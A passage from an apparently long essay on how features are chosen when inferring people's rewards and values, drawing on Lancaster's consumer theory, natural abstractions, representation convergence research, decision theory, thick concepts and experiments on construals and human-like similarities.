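Economists faced a more practical version of the problem. Traditional consumer theory begins with a ranking of bundles of goods, and a ranking of existing goods says nothing about a good that nobody has yet sold. In *A New Approach to Consumer Theory* (1966), the economist Kelvin Lancaster proposed that people want the characteristics of goods and not the goods as such. In the simplest version,

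z = Bx,

where x lists the amounts of each good that a person consumes, B gives the amount of each characteristic in one unit of each good, and z lists the resulting totals. The person's utility depends on z. Lancaster took B to be objective. Anyone can measure the caffeine in a cup of coffee, and it is the same for every drinker. Only the value that a person places on caffeine is personal.

Suppose a café sells coffee, cola and tea at the same price, and a noisily rational customer with β = 1 chooses among them. The customer values each drink as a weighted sum of its caffeine and sweetness, each on a simple scale. The café then introduces iced coffee.

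| Drink | Caffeine | Sweetness | Value | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 4 | 0 | 2 | 51% | 34% |
| Cola | 1 | 4 | 1.5 | 31% | 20% |
| Tea | 2 | 0 | 1 | 19% | 12% |
| Iced coffee | 3 | 2 | 2 | – | 34% |

The original shares determine the weights. The logarithm of the ratio of coffee's share to tea's is 1, and coffee has two more units of caffeine, so the weight on caffeine is 0.5. The same calculation for cola and tea gives a weight of 0.25 on sweetness. Iced coffee is then worth 3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 = 2, and we can predict its share before anyone has bought it.

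With a free table, the value of iced coffee would be a new unknown. If we knew only that the customer ranks coffee above cola and cola above tea, iced coffee could come anywhere in the order. The characteristics narrow this down even if we know only the ranking. The ranking holds only if the weight on sweetness is between a quarter and three quarters of the weight on caffeine, and any weights in that range put iced coffee above cola. We still can't tell whether it also ranks above coffee.

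The prediction has a known weakness, because the choice formula takes the same fraction of customers from every existing drink. Iced coffee would probably take more from coffee, which it resembles, than from tea. The choice of columns is a more serious problem for the claim that good features are facts about the world. A drink also has a colour, a temperature, a country of origin and a number of letters in its name, all as measurable as caffeine. Lancaster's theory makes the entries in B objective once we have chosen the characteristics, but that choice depends on what customers respond to. If they buy iced coffee because it is cold, the table above will mislead the café.

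### Information that matters at a distance

Physics suggests a way to choose features without asking what anyone wants. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but for most purposes a few numbers are enough, such as its pressure, volume and temperature. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, has tried to turn this observation into a general definition. In slides for a talk, Wentworth, in *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, uses the gas law alongside examples from billiards and electronics. An abstraction of a system X is a summary f(X) that preserves everything relevant to distant parts of the world:

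P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)) for any Y far away from X.

Once we know the summary, the remaining details of X don't help us predict Y. "Far away" can mean distant in space or time, or separated by many steps of cause and effect.

For example, suppose the temperature of room 2 in the house varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 5 degrees, and each small patch of air differs from the room's temperature by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 1 degree. Readings from two patches then have a correlation of 0.96. But once we know the room's temperature, knowing the reading from one patch doesn't help us predict the other. The room's temperature is all that the patches have in common, so it is a good abstraction of the room.

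*Abstractions as Redundant Information* builds on this repetition by defining a good abstraction as information that appears in many places. For example, we can learn how fast a gear is turning from any small piece of its metal, and then predict the motion of the other pieces. The article sketches a proof that this definition is equivalent to the one about distance.

According to the explainer *What is the "natural abstraction hypothesis"?*, the hypothesis is that most systems have such short summaries, that these match the concepts people typically use, and that a wide variety of minds will learn roughly the same ones. If this is true, a machine that learns to predict the world will acquire concepts such as "warm", "chair" and "person" without being taught them, and the observer can use them as features.

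The definition leaves open which distant things Y are worth predicting, and different choices can lead to different summaries. *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent* (Soto, 2024) reports a conversation with Wentworth about whether abstractions depend on the observer's goals, with pressure as an example. People push on gases with pistons and measure them with gauges that average over vast numbers of molecules. A creature small enough to be knocked about by individual molecules would want to know where those molecules were.

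Wentworth's definition also admits features that reward inference needs to exclude. A person's habits are highly redundant information. If someone always goes to the warm room, we can learn this by watching them on any day and use it to predict every other day. The feature "what this person usually does here" is therefore an excellent abstraction by this standard, even though it lets the copying reward back in.

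Evidence for the hypothesis has been slow to arrive. Almost two years after the announcement of a project to test it, critics complained that there had still been no major empirical test, although research on the internals of neural networks was making progress on the related question of whether different networks learn the same features.

### Do separate networks converge?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes it as the claim that images, texts and sounds are partial views of one underlying reality, and that neural networks' internal representations become more alike as the networks grow and improve because they approach the structure of that reality. If true, this would support the second half of Wentworth's hypothesis, that different minds learn the same concepts.

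Researchers compare two networks by checking which items each one treats as similar, because each network arranges its information differently and the numbers inside them can't be compared one by one. Suppose we give 1,000 photographs to a vision network and their captions to a language model, then list each item's ten nearest neighbours in each network. If the two lists share three neighbours on average, the networks score 0.3, while unrelated networks would score about 0.01 by chance. Using measures of this type, Huh and colleagues found that more capable language models were more similar to vision models.

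The result depends on the measure. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) quotes their observation that centred kernel alignment, a different measure, showed only "a very weak trend", even between models that handle the same kind of data. Centred kernel alignment compares the similarities between all pairs of items, so distant pairs count as well as close ones.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that making networks deeper or wider can also distort similarity scores by systematically raising them. For example, if a researcher reports the best match between any two layers, deeper networks have more chances of a lucky match. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the items, so that each photograph was paired with the wrong caption, and comparing the real score with the scores from many shuffles. After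 the correction, most of the apparent convergence on the global measures disappeared. There was still substantial agreement between networks about which items are neighbours, though not about how far apart those neighbours are.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) questions whether the agreement is only local. It separates which items are related from how large the distances between them are, and tests both at small and large scales. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), which compares the rival accounts, the study found that relations converge at both scales. The large-scale evidence comes from minimum spanning trees, which connect all the items using links with the smallest total distance. *From Plato to Aristotle* proposes describing what two networks share by listing all the similarity tests they pass, instead of looking for a single thing that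 converges.

Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that the trend continues in the newest models. More capable vision and language models still align better with each other, provided the captions are clean and informative. Separately trained vision and language networks can even be more alike than the two halves of a system trained to match images with text, but they remain much less alike than two networks that handle the same kind of data.

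Two networks can share the same neighbours but differ in their distances, and this can lead an observer to infer different rewards. Suppose one network places four rooms along a line at 0, 1, 10 and 12, and another places them at 0, 3, 20 and 22. Each room has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, and the spanning trees have the same links. If the observer learns that the first room has a reward of 0 and the second a reward of 1, and fits a reward proportional to position, the fourth room is worth 12 using the first network and about 7 using the second. With more than one dimension, the fourth room could even be rated good using one network and bad using the other. Shared neighbours therefore help an observer to guess the reward of a room that closely resembles a familiar one, as a kernel does, but they give little help with rooms unlike any that the person has visited.

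Some reward models already disagree in this way. Those that Christian and colleagues built on Gemma and Llama still differed after identical training, so any convergence between the two language models was not enough to make the inferred rewards agree.

### Shared data and shared purposes

Even complete convergence would have more than one possible explanation. Nearly all large networks learn from photographs that people chose to take and text that people chose to write. A caption might mention the dog but not the exact shade of the carpet because its writer thought readers would care about the dog. Herbst and colleagues found that convergence depends on informative captions. A common reality behind images and text could explain this, but so could people's shared habit of noticing the same things. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* points out that similarity scores also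 depend on the items researchers use to compare the networks. Those items, like the training data, usually come from people.

Networks trained on data that nobody selected for human interest, such as continuous sonar recordings, would provide a better test, as would networks that learn by acting. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence among models that predict the effects of actions as largely unexplored, and investigates whether learning to make consistent predictions causes that convergence. These models are closer to what reward inference needs, because a reward function has to score the results of someone's actions.

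If the world turned out to be responsible for the shared features, an observer could be more confident that a machine's feature for warmth was warmth and not something like "warm-then-cold". The observer would still have to find out which of those features people care about. Atmospheric pressure, for example, helps predict the weather, but few people care about it for its own sake.

Some things people care about are nearly useless for prediction. A couple may want the ring they exchanged at their wedding and refuse an exact copy. The two rings have the same weight and composition and will behave identically in any experiment, so telling them apart would not help a network predict how rings behave. Naturalness does not favour the original either, because Lewis counted properties that depend on things outside an object as less natural, and having been part of a wedding is such a property. An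 observer who took every feature from physics, or from whatever predicts best, would treat the rings as interchangeable.

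## The case that good features reflect human values

A list of features that leaves out the wedding ring's history implies that the couple don't care about it, because the ring and its copy then get the same reward whatever the weights are. Adding a feature assumes much less, because its weight may turn out to be zero. But an observer who adds every feature that anyone might care about ends up with a free reward table again. The observer therefore has to leave some differences out, and leaving one out amounts to claiming that it doesn't matter. On this view, the observer makes part of the value judgement before inferring anything.

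The view has a psychological version, in which good features depend on what a particular person cares about, and a normative version, in which they depend on what it is reasonable to care about. Decision theorists have argued over which version to accept.

### Circular choices

Many decision theorists agree with David Hume that no preference is irrational by itself, and think rationality only requires a person's preferences to be consistent. Consistency includes transitivity, which means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome argued that transitivity rules out no preferences until we decide which outcomes count as different.

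Mamou (2018) reconstructs Broome's example of a man called Maurice in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, and rather visit Rome than go mountaineering. But if the choice is between mountaineering and home, he goes mountaineering. No set of three numbers, one for each option, can reproduce these choices. Maurice explains that staying at home looks cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, but not when it is Rome. If staying at home counts as a different outcome in each case, his preferences are no longer circular.

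| Maurice's choice | With one outcome called "home" | With two outcomes called "home" |
|---|---|---|
| Home over Rome | Home must exceed Rome | 3 exceeds 2 |
| Rome over mountaineering | Rome must exceed mountaineering | 2 exceeds 1 |
| Mountaineering over home | Mountaineering must exceed home | 1 exceeds 0 |

The same approach can make any pattern of choices fit a reward function. We treat each option in each choice as a separate outcome, then give 1 to whatever the person picked and 0 to whatever they turned down. This is the copying reward again. Ten options make 45 pairs and about 35 trillion patterns of choice. Only about one in ten million of those patterns is transitive, but all of them fit a reward function if every option counts as a new outcome each time it is offered.

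Broome's remedy was to count two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice may then distinguish the two ways of staying at home if wanting to avoid looking cowardly is a good reason to prefer one of them; otherwise, his choices are irrational. Broome also considered letting Maurice draw the distinction but requiring him to be indifferent unless he has a good reason for a preference. In reward inference these two rules are equivalent, because leaving out a feature allows the same rewards as fixing its weight at zero. Under either rule, someone must judge what is worth caring about before checking whether Maurice is consistent.

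Followers of Hume can't accept either rule, since both condemn some preferences regardless of a person's other preferences. Dreier replied in 1996 that we should ask Maurice. If he cares about how turning down the mountaineering trip looks, the distinction is legitimate. If he just hadn't noticed that his preferences are circular, he is irrational. Dreier's test is whether Maurice would prefer staying at home, when the alternative is Rome, over going mountaineering. We can't learn this from his behaviour, because once mountaineering is an option, he would be staying at home with mountaineering as the alternative.

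Mamou objects with the example of Mauricette, who makes the same three choices for a different reason. She loves skiing and Rome, but Rome makes her homesick if she knows she could have stayed at home. Her preferences make sense, but they fail Dreier's test because, in her case, Rome is the option that has to be split in two, according to whether she could have stayed at home.

Mauricette also illustrates a problem for reward inference. Suppose she and Maurice must each choose between mountaineering and home, and nobody will find out what the alternative was. Maurice can stay at home without looking like a coward, while Mauricette will still go mountaineering. An observer who has seen only their earlier choices can't predict this difference without knowing which feature each of them cares about.

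Mamou's own defence of Hume is that decision theory starts from a description that is supposed to include everything the person cares about. Judging whether that description is right belongs to a separate theory. This may answer Broome's argument against Hume's followers, but an observer still has to choose a description.

Knowing what influences people's choices isn't always enough to choose the features. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. Most participants prefer saving 200 of them for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the same options are described in terms of deaths, most prefer a one-in-three chance that nobody dies to the certainty that 400 die. If the only feature is the number of survivors, these preferences contradict each other. Adding a feature for whether the description mentions saving or dying removes the contradiction.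 The wording does influence people, but few of them would want a machine to choose a health policy by its wording. Leaving that feature out is a judgement about which influences should count.

### Properties that move a person

In *Where do preferences come from?*, Dietrich and List (2010) formalize the psychological version. They build on Lancaster's idea that people want the characteristics of goods, and add that a person may have only some of these characteristics in mind at any moment. In their model, a person has a stable ranking of combinations of characteristics, and prefers one option to another if its characteristics, counting only those currently in mind, form a higher-ranked combination.

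Their example has four cakes, which may be sweet, healthy, both or neither. The person ranks "sweet and healthy" first, then "healthy", then "sweet", then neither. This one ranking produces a different order of cakes in each state of mind.

| Properties in mind | Resulting order of the cakes |
|---|---|
| Sweet and healthy | Both, healthy only, sweet only, neither |
| Sweet | The two sweet cakes tie, above the other two |
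| Healthy | The two healthy cakes tie, above the other two |
| None | All four tie |

Dietrich and List derive the model from two assumptions. A person is indifferent between options that share all the properties they have in mind, and bringing a new property to mind doesn't change their preference between two options that both lack it. They prove that preferences fit the model if and only if both assumptions hold, provided that whenever two sets of properties can each be in mind, their overlap can be too. The model can also be wrong about someone. Three yes-or-no properties can sort options into at most eight grades, so a model in which a person never has more than three in mind is wrong if they rank nine cakes without a tie.

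An observer who assumes a fixed reward can misread such a person. Suppose the person would rank health above sweetness if they thought about both, but they think only about taste on half of all days and only about health on the other half. Offered a sweet, unhealthy cake and a healthy one that isn't sweet, they pick each half the time. An observer who models them as noisily rational would infer that they weight sweetness and health equally, even though their choice on any given day is entirely predictable.

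The model does not settle which of a person's states of mind a machine should serve. Dietrich and List describe a man fighting an alcohol addiction who stays out of a bar because he expects the tempting properties of wine to reverse his preference once he is inside. They therefore distinguish the properties that motivate a person in a given situation from those that should. Psychology can discover which properties motivate the man in the bar, but a machine that helps him also needs a reason to act on the preference he had before going in.

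### Choosing what to measure

Decision analysts, who advise organisations on complicated choices, have to settle such questions in practice. Schwarz, comparing their methods with Dietrich and List's model, notes that the standard approach represents each option as a list of attributes and assigns utilities to the combinations. In 2005, Ralph Keeney and Robin Gregory proposed criteria for choosing these attributes. An attribute should be unambiguous, directly describe the consequence that matters, and cover the full range of possible consequences. Any value judgements built into it should be reasonable. People must be able to understand it and obtain the information it requires. An analyst applies these criteria only after the organisation has said what it wants to achieve.

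Even a simple count can contain a value judgement. Suppose one safety measure would save ten people with ten years left to live each, and another would save three people with 50 years left each. Counting lives favours the first measure by ten to three, while counting years of life favours the second by 150 to 100. Both counts are factual, but an observer who includes only the number of lives has decided that the years each person has left don't matter, and changing the weight on that feature can't reverse the decision.

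### Can a description capture cruelty?

We can count lives without agreeing on what they are worth, but it is less clear that we can identify cruelty as neutrally. Philosophers call "cruel", "kind" and "courageous" thick concepts because they seem to both describe and evaluate an act. In 1981, John McDowell suggested that the acts we call cruel may have nothing in common that is visible to someone who doesn't share the outlook behind the word. For example, a surgeon's cut usually isn't cruel but a birthday present can be, and keeping silent may be cruel to one friend and kind to another.

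McDowell accepted that cruelty depends on the facts, so two acts can't differ in cruelty unless they differ in some other way. But in a passage that Väyrynen quotes in *Shapelessness in Context*, he argued that this dependence doesn't guarantee a pattern in the facts. In reward terms, it guarantees a table that lists every possible act as cruel or not, but the table may have no shorter description in neutral language. Philosophers call this possibility shapelessness.

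Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in 2000 that people learn the word "cruel" from a limited number of cases and then apply it to new ones, which nobody could do if the cases had no descriptive pattern. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013) offers a limited defence of shapelessness and discusses another of their arguments, that shapelessness conflicts with the truism that words apply to things because of how those things are.

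Learning theory shows that a concept takes far fewer examples to learn when it follows a simple pattern. Suppose 20 yes-or-no facts describe each act, which allows for about a million different acts. Suppose also that an act is cruel exactly when some particular facts hold and some others don't. By a standard bound, with about 500 random, correctly labelled examples, any rule of this kind that fits them all will have an error rate of at most 5%, with 95% confidence. If cruelty follows no pattern, 500 labels give no information about the other acts, and a learner would have to see nearly all of them.

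A defender of McDowell can answer that children don't learn the word "cruel" from neutral facts alone. A child who hears that an act was cruel may already feel sorry for the victim, and that feeling helps the child group the cases. The cases then share a pattern, but the pattern includes human reactions. If Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right, a machine that has no such reactions and receives only neutral descriptions will still learn to recognise cruelty in new cases, given enough examples. If McDowell is right, the machine may learn the examples perfectly and still fail on new ones. A language model that uses the word well doesn't settle the matter, because it has learned from text full of human reactions.

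Väyrynen weakens McDowell's side in two ways. McDowell set out only to show that shapelessness is possible, and Väyrynen finds no direct argument in the literature that it is true. Shapelessness also wouldn't be special to values, since "pain" and "belief" may apply to states with no physical similarity. Even for an ordinary feature like being a dog, nobody can write down a short rule that picks it out from the raw numbers in a photograph, yet networks learn to recognise dogs from examples. The lack of a definition of cruelty is therefore weak evidence that a machine couldn't learn it.

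### Values in a person's own model

A feature can also be hard to find because it exists only in a person's picture of the world. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth argued that people's values are about the variables in their own models of the world, many of which they never observe directly. Suppose someone leaves a room whenever the floorboards creak, because they think the noise means a burglar. An observer with a feature for noise but none for burglars will give noise a negative weight, and a machine that maximises this reward will silence the floorboards. Adding a feature for burglars would solve this problem. But Wentworth also considered someone who cares about the happiness of ghosts. Nothing in the world corresponds to that variable, so it is unclear what a machine should do for this person. Wentworth's work on natural abstraction is partly an attempt to show that most of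 what people care about has a counterpart in the world.

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that a reward function also loses the relations between a person's values, because it reduces a hierarchy to a single scale. For example, someone may want silence only so they can sleep, but a machine can't infer from a weight on silence that earplugs would work just as well.

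People also leave things out of their mental models to save effort. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2021), Mark Ho and colleagues proposed that people choose a simplified picture of a task, called a construal, by weighing its complexity against how well it lets them act. The researchers registered their model's predictions in advance, and these explained which obstacles in a maze people were aware of and could later remember.

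*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) illustrates the trade-off with a driver who is overtaking. Suppose attending to an object takes 1 unit of effort, and ignoring a car in the passing lane adds a 5% chance of a crash as bad as 100 units of effort. Attending to the car avoids an expected loss of 5 units, so it is worth the effort. Attending to a billboard isn't, unless the driver needs petrol and the billboard shows the price. What people represent therefore depends partly on what they want. An observer who copies the features one driver uses on one trip will get a list that reflects the driver's goals on that trip.

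### Mistaking ignorance for preference

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky et al., 2023) examines what happens when an observer ignores construals. In its example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard that can only be reached through a building she doesn't know is unlocked. She goes to the restaurant, and an observer who assumes she knows about the route concludes that she prefers fast food.

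They give an upper limit on how much such an observer can lose by using the true transitions T instead of the transitions T̃ that the person has in mind:

loss ≤ γ · R_max / (1 − γ)² · max ‖T − T̃‖₁,

where R_max is the largest absolute reward and the last factor is the largest total difference between the true and imagined probabilities for any action. If Alice thinks an open door is locked, this factor is 2. With a discount of 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the limit is 180. But no two policies can differ in value by more than 20 under these conditions, so for a mistake as large as Alice's the formula gives no useful information. Whether such mistakes matter in practice is a question for experiments.

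Rane and colleagues built three small mazes, each with a pink goal and a yellow one. Some blocks had light blue notches that a person could walk through, but a simulated person who hadn't noticed them walked around the whole block. One such person preferred pink but could reach it without the notches in only one maze, so they went to pink once and to yellow twice. An observer who inferred only the reward confidently but wrongly concluded that this person preferred yellow, while an observer who also considered whether the person had noticed the notches correctly inferred a preference for pink.

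A simplified calculation explains the difference. Suppose people who think they can reach both goals go to their preferred one 95% of the time, and people who can reach only one goal go to that one. The table gives the probability of one visit to pink and two to yellow under each hypothesis.

| Preferred goal | Notices the notches | Doesn't notice them |
|---|---|---|
| Pink | 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.002 | 0.95 × 1 × 1 = 0.95 |
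| Yellow | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.045 | 0.05 × 1 × 1 = 0.05 |

An observer who assumes everyone notices the notches compares only the numbers in the middle column and gives yellow a probability of 95%. An observer who starts with equal probabilities for all four hypotheses gives pink 91%.

The researchers then showed the paths to 100 people and asked what each simulated person preferred. In the difficult case, 70% answered correctly, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three. Across the four cases, people's answers correlated at 0.97 with those of the observer that considered construals and at 0.76 with those of the other observer, but four cases are too few for a precise comparison. The instructions told participants that the notches were easy to miss, and that each simulated person would always choose their preferred goal if they thought they could reach it.

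Rane and colleagues acknowledge that they knew in advance which feature people might overlook, so their observer had to consider only two construals. If it had allowed every possible construal, it would have faced a version of the Armstrong–Mindermann problem, because some false belief about the maze can explain almost any path under almost any preference. An observer that allows for what people overlook therefore needs a short list of things they might plausibly overlook.

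### Human-like similarities

A machine might avoid some of these errors if it grouped situations as people do. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, 2023) tested whether this helps it learn what people value. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. They asked people to judge how similar the actions were and to rate the morality of each from 0 to 100. They also obtained similarity scores from 16 text-embedding models and several versions of GPT.

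Each set of similarity scores served as a kernel for a simple learning program. Suppose the program learns that people disapprove of stealing sweets. If its kernel scores stealing a bicycle as similar, the program predicts that people will disapprove of that too. With a kernel that scores the two as unrelated, it may have to try stealing a bicycle to learn whether people disapprove.

The program had 1,000 turns to learn from 25 of the actions. At each turn it chose one of ten actions and received a noisy version of that action's rating. Wynn and colleagues then tested it on the other 25 actions without further learning. Kernels closer to people's similarity judgements led to higher ratings and fewer immoral choices during both learning and testing. Similarities between the familiar actions and the new ones mattered most, as the researchers had predicted from their theory. When they gradually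 blended a language model's similarity scores with the human ones, performance improved for every model.

The researchers repeated the experiment with ratings of ten qualities, including fairness and honesty, and found broadly the same result. The exception was difficulty, where human-like kernels didn't significantly improve predictions of people's ratings for the new actions. Wynn and colleagues suggest this is because difficulty varies too much from person to person. In a control experiment where the reward was the number of characters in an action's description, human similarity judgements were of little use, but a kernel based on length worked well. Length is an objective feature, but it groups actions in a way that has nothing to do with what people value.

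The results fit the view that good features reflect human values, but people who judge how similar two thefts are may already be thinking about how wrong each theft is, in which case the similarity scores contain some of the moral ratings. The simulations that Wynn and colleagues ran before collecting human data can't rule out this possibility, because they computed the ideal similarities directly from the moral scores. The same doubt applies to the similarity questions in *SIRL*. Human-like similarities may also matter less for chatbots. When nine chatbots did the task in text, most averaged less than one immoral choice, and the correlation between human-like similarities and reward was only 0.1.

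### A middle position

A natural compromise is that whether a feature is present is an empirical question, while whether it belongs in the reward is an evaluative one. According to *Disentangling the Thick Concept Argument*, Charles Stevenson and Richard Hare analysed moral language in a similar way, holding that calling an act cruel means roughly that it has certain descriptive qualities and that the speaker disapproves of it because of them. This analysis has the same structure as a linear reward, with the descriptive qualities as the feature and the disapproval as a negative weight.

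The compromise works well for warmth, which a thermometer can measure but which matters only because the person cares about it. It also works for the wedding ring. A witness could confirm which of two identical rings was at the wedding, but nobody would think to record this without knowing that people care about such things. In the safety measures example, anyone can count either lives or years, and the disagreement is over which to count.

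Cruelty is a harder case for the compromise, which implies that someone who feels no disapproval of cruelty should be able to learn which acts are cruel. In *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*, Croom describes this as a commitment of the view that McDowell attacked. The claim is somewhat plausible, since an anthropologist can learn to predict what a community will call sacrilege without sharing its religion. But the anthropologist does this partly by imagining how believers would react, and so still relies on their evaluative outlook.

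Engineers can get around the problem by training a classifier on people's verdicts. What a given group of people would call cruel is an empirical question, even if cruelty itself isn't. The resulting feature depends on human values, but a machine can learn it without having those values. Substituting verdicts for cruelty itself leads to errors when the verdicts are wrong or incomplete. If the raters have never thought about a new kind of harm, the classifier has no verdicts on it to learn from, and nothing prevents a machine that avoids only what they would call cruel from causing that harm.

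The compromise therefore holds for most features that an observer would use. An observer can find candidate features and ways to measure them by studying the world, but the reason for keeping one feature and dropping another has to come from the person. For thick concepts, even measurement may require human judgement.

### Whose features?

If features depend on people's values, people with different values may need different features. A shared list of features can handle disagreement about weights. If one person likes warm rooms and another likes cool ones, the observer can infer a positive weight on temperature for the first and a negative weight for the second. Disagreement about which features belong on the list is harder to detect. Suppose the features of a meal are taste, price and nutrition. Someone who avoids beef for religious reasons will turn down beef dishes that are tasty, cheap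 and nutritious, and the observer may conclude that they choose carelessly or dislike good food.

The people who supply the judgements can leave such gaps unintentionally. Wynn and colleagues collected ratings from English-speaking internet users in the United States, and say that this group doesn't represent all perspectives. They also averaged 20 people's ratings for each score. If ten people rate an action at 90 and ten rate it at 10, the average is 50, a rating none of them gave. The average also leaves out the features that would explain the split, such as religion or upbringing.

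One solution is to combine everyone's lists and let each person's weights show which features they use. This keeps more people's true rewards among the candidates, but each added feature requires more data and may be confounded with others. The combined list would also include features that many people would want left out. A landlord may care about the ethnicity of tenants, and the psychological version of the view would put ethnicity on the list because it affects his choices. Broome's rule would exclude it if there is no good reason for the preference, but someone has to judge that for the landlord. If an engineer leaves ethnicity out, the inferred reward will describe the landlord less accurately, and a machine that uses it to choose tenants will be less able to discriminate.
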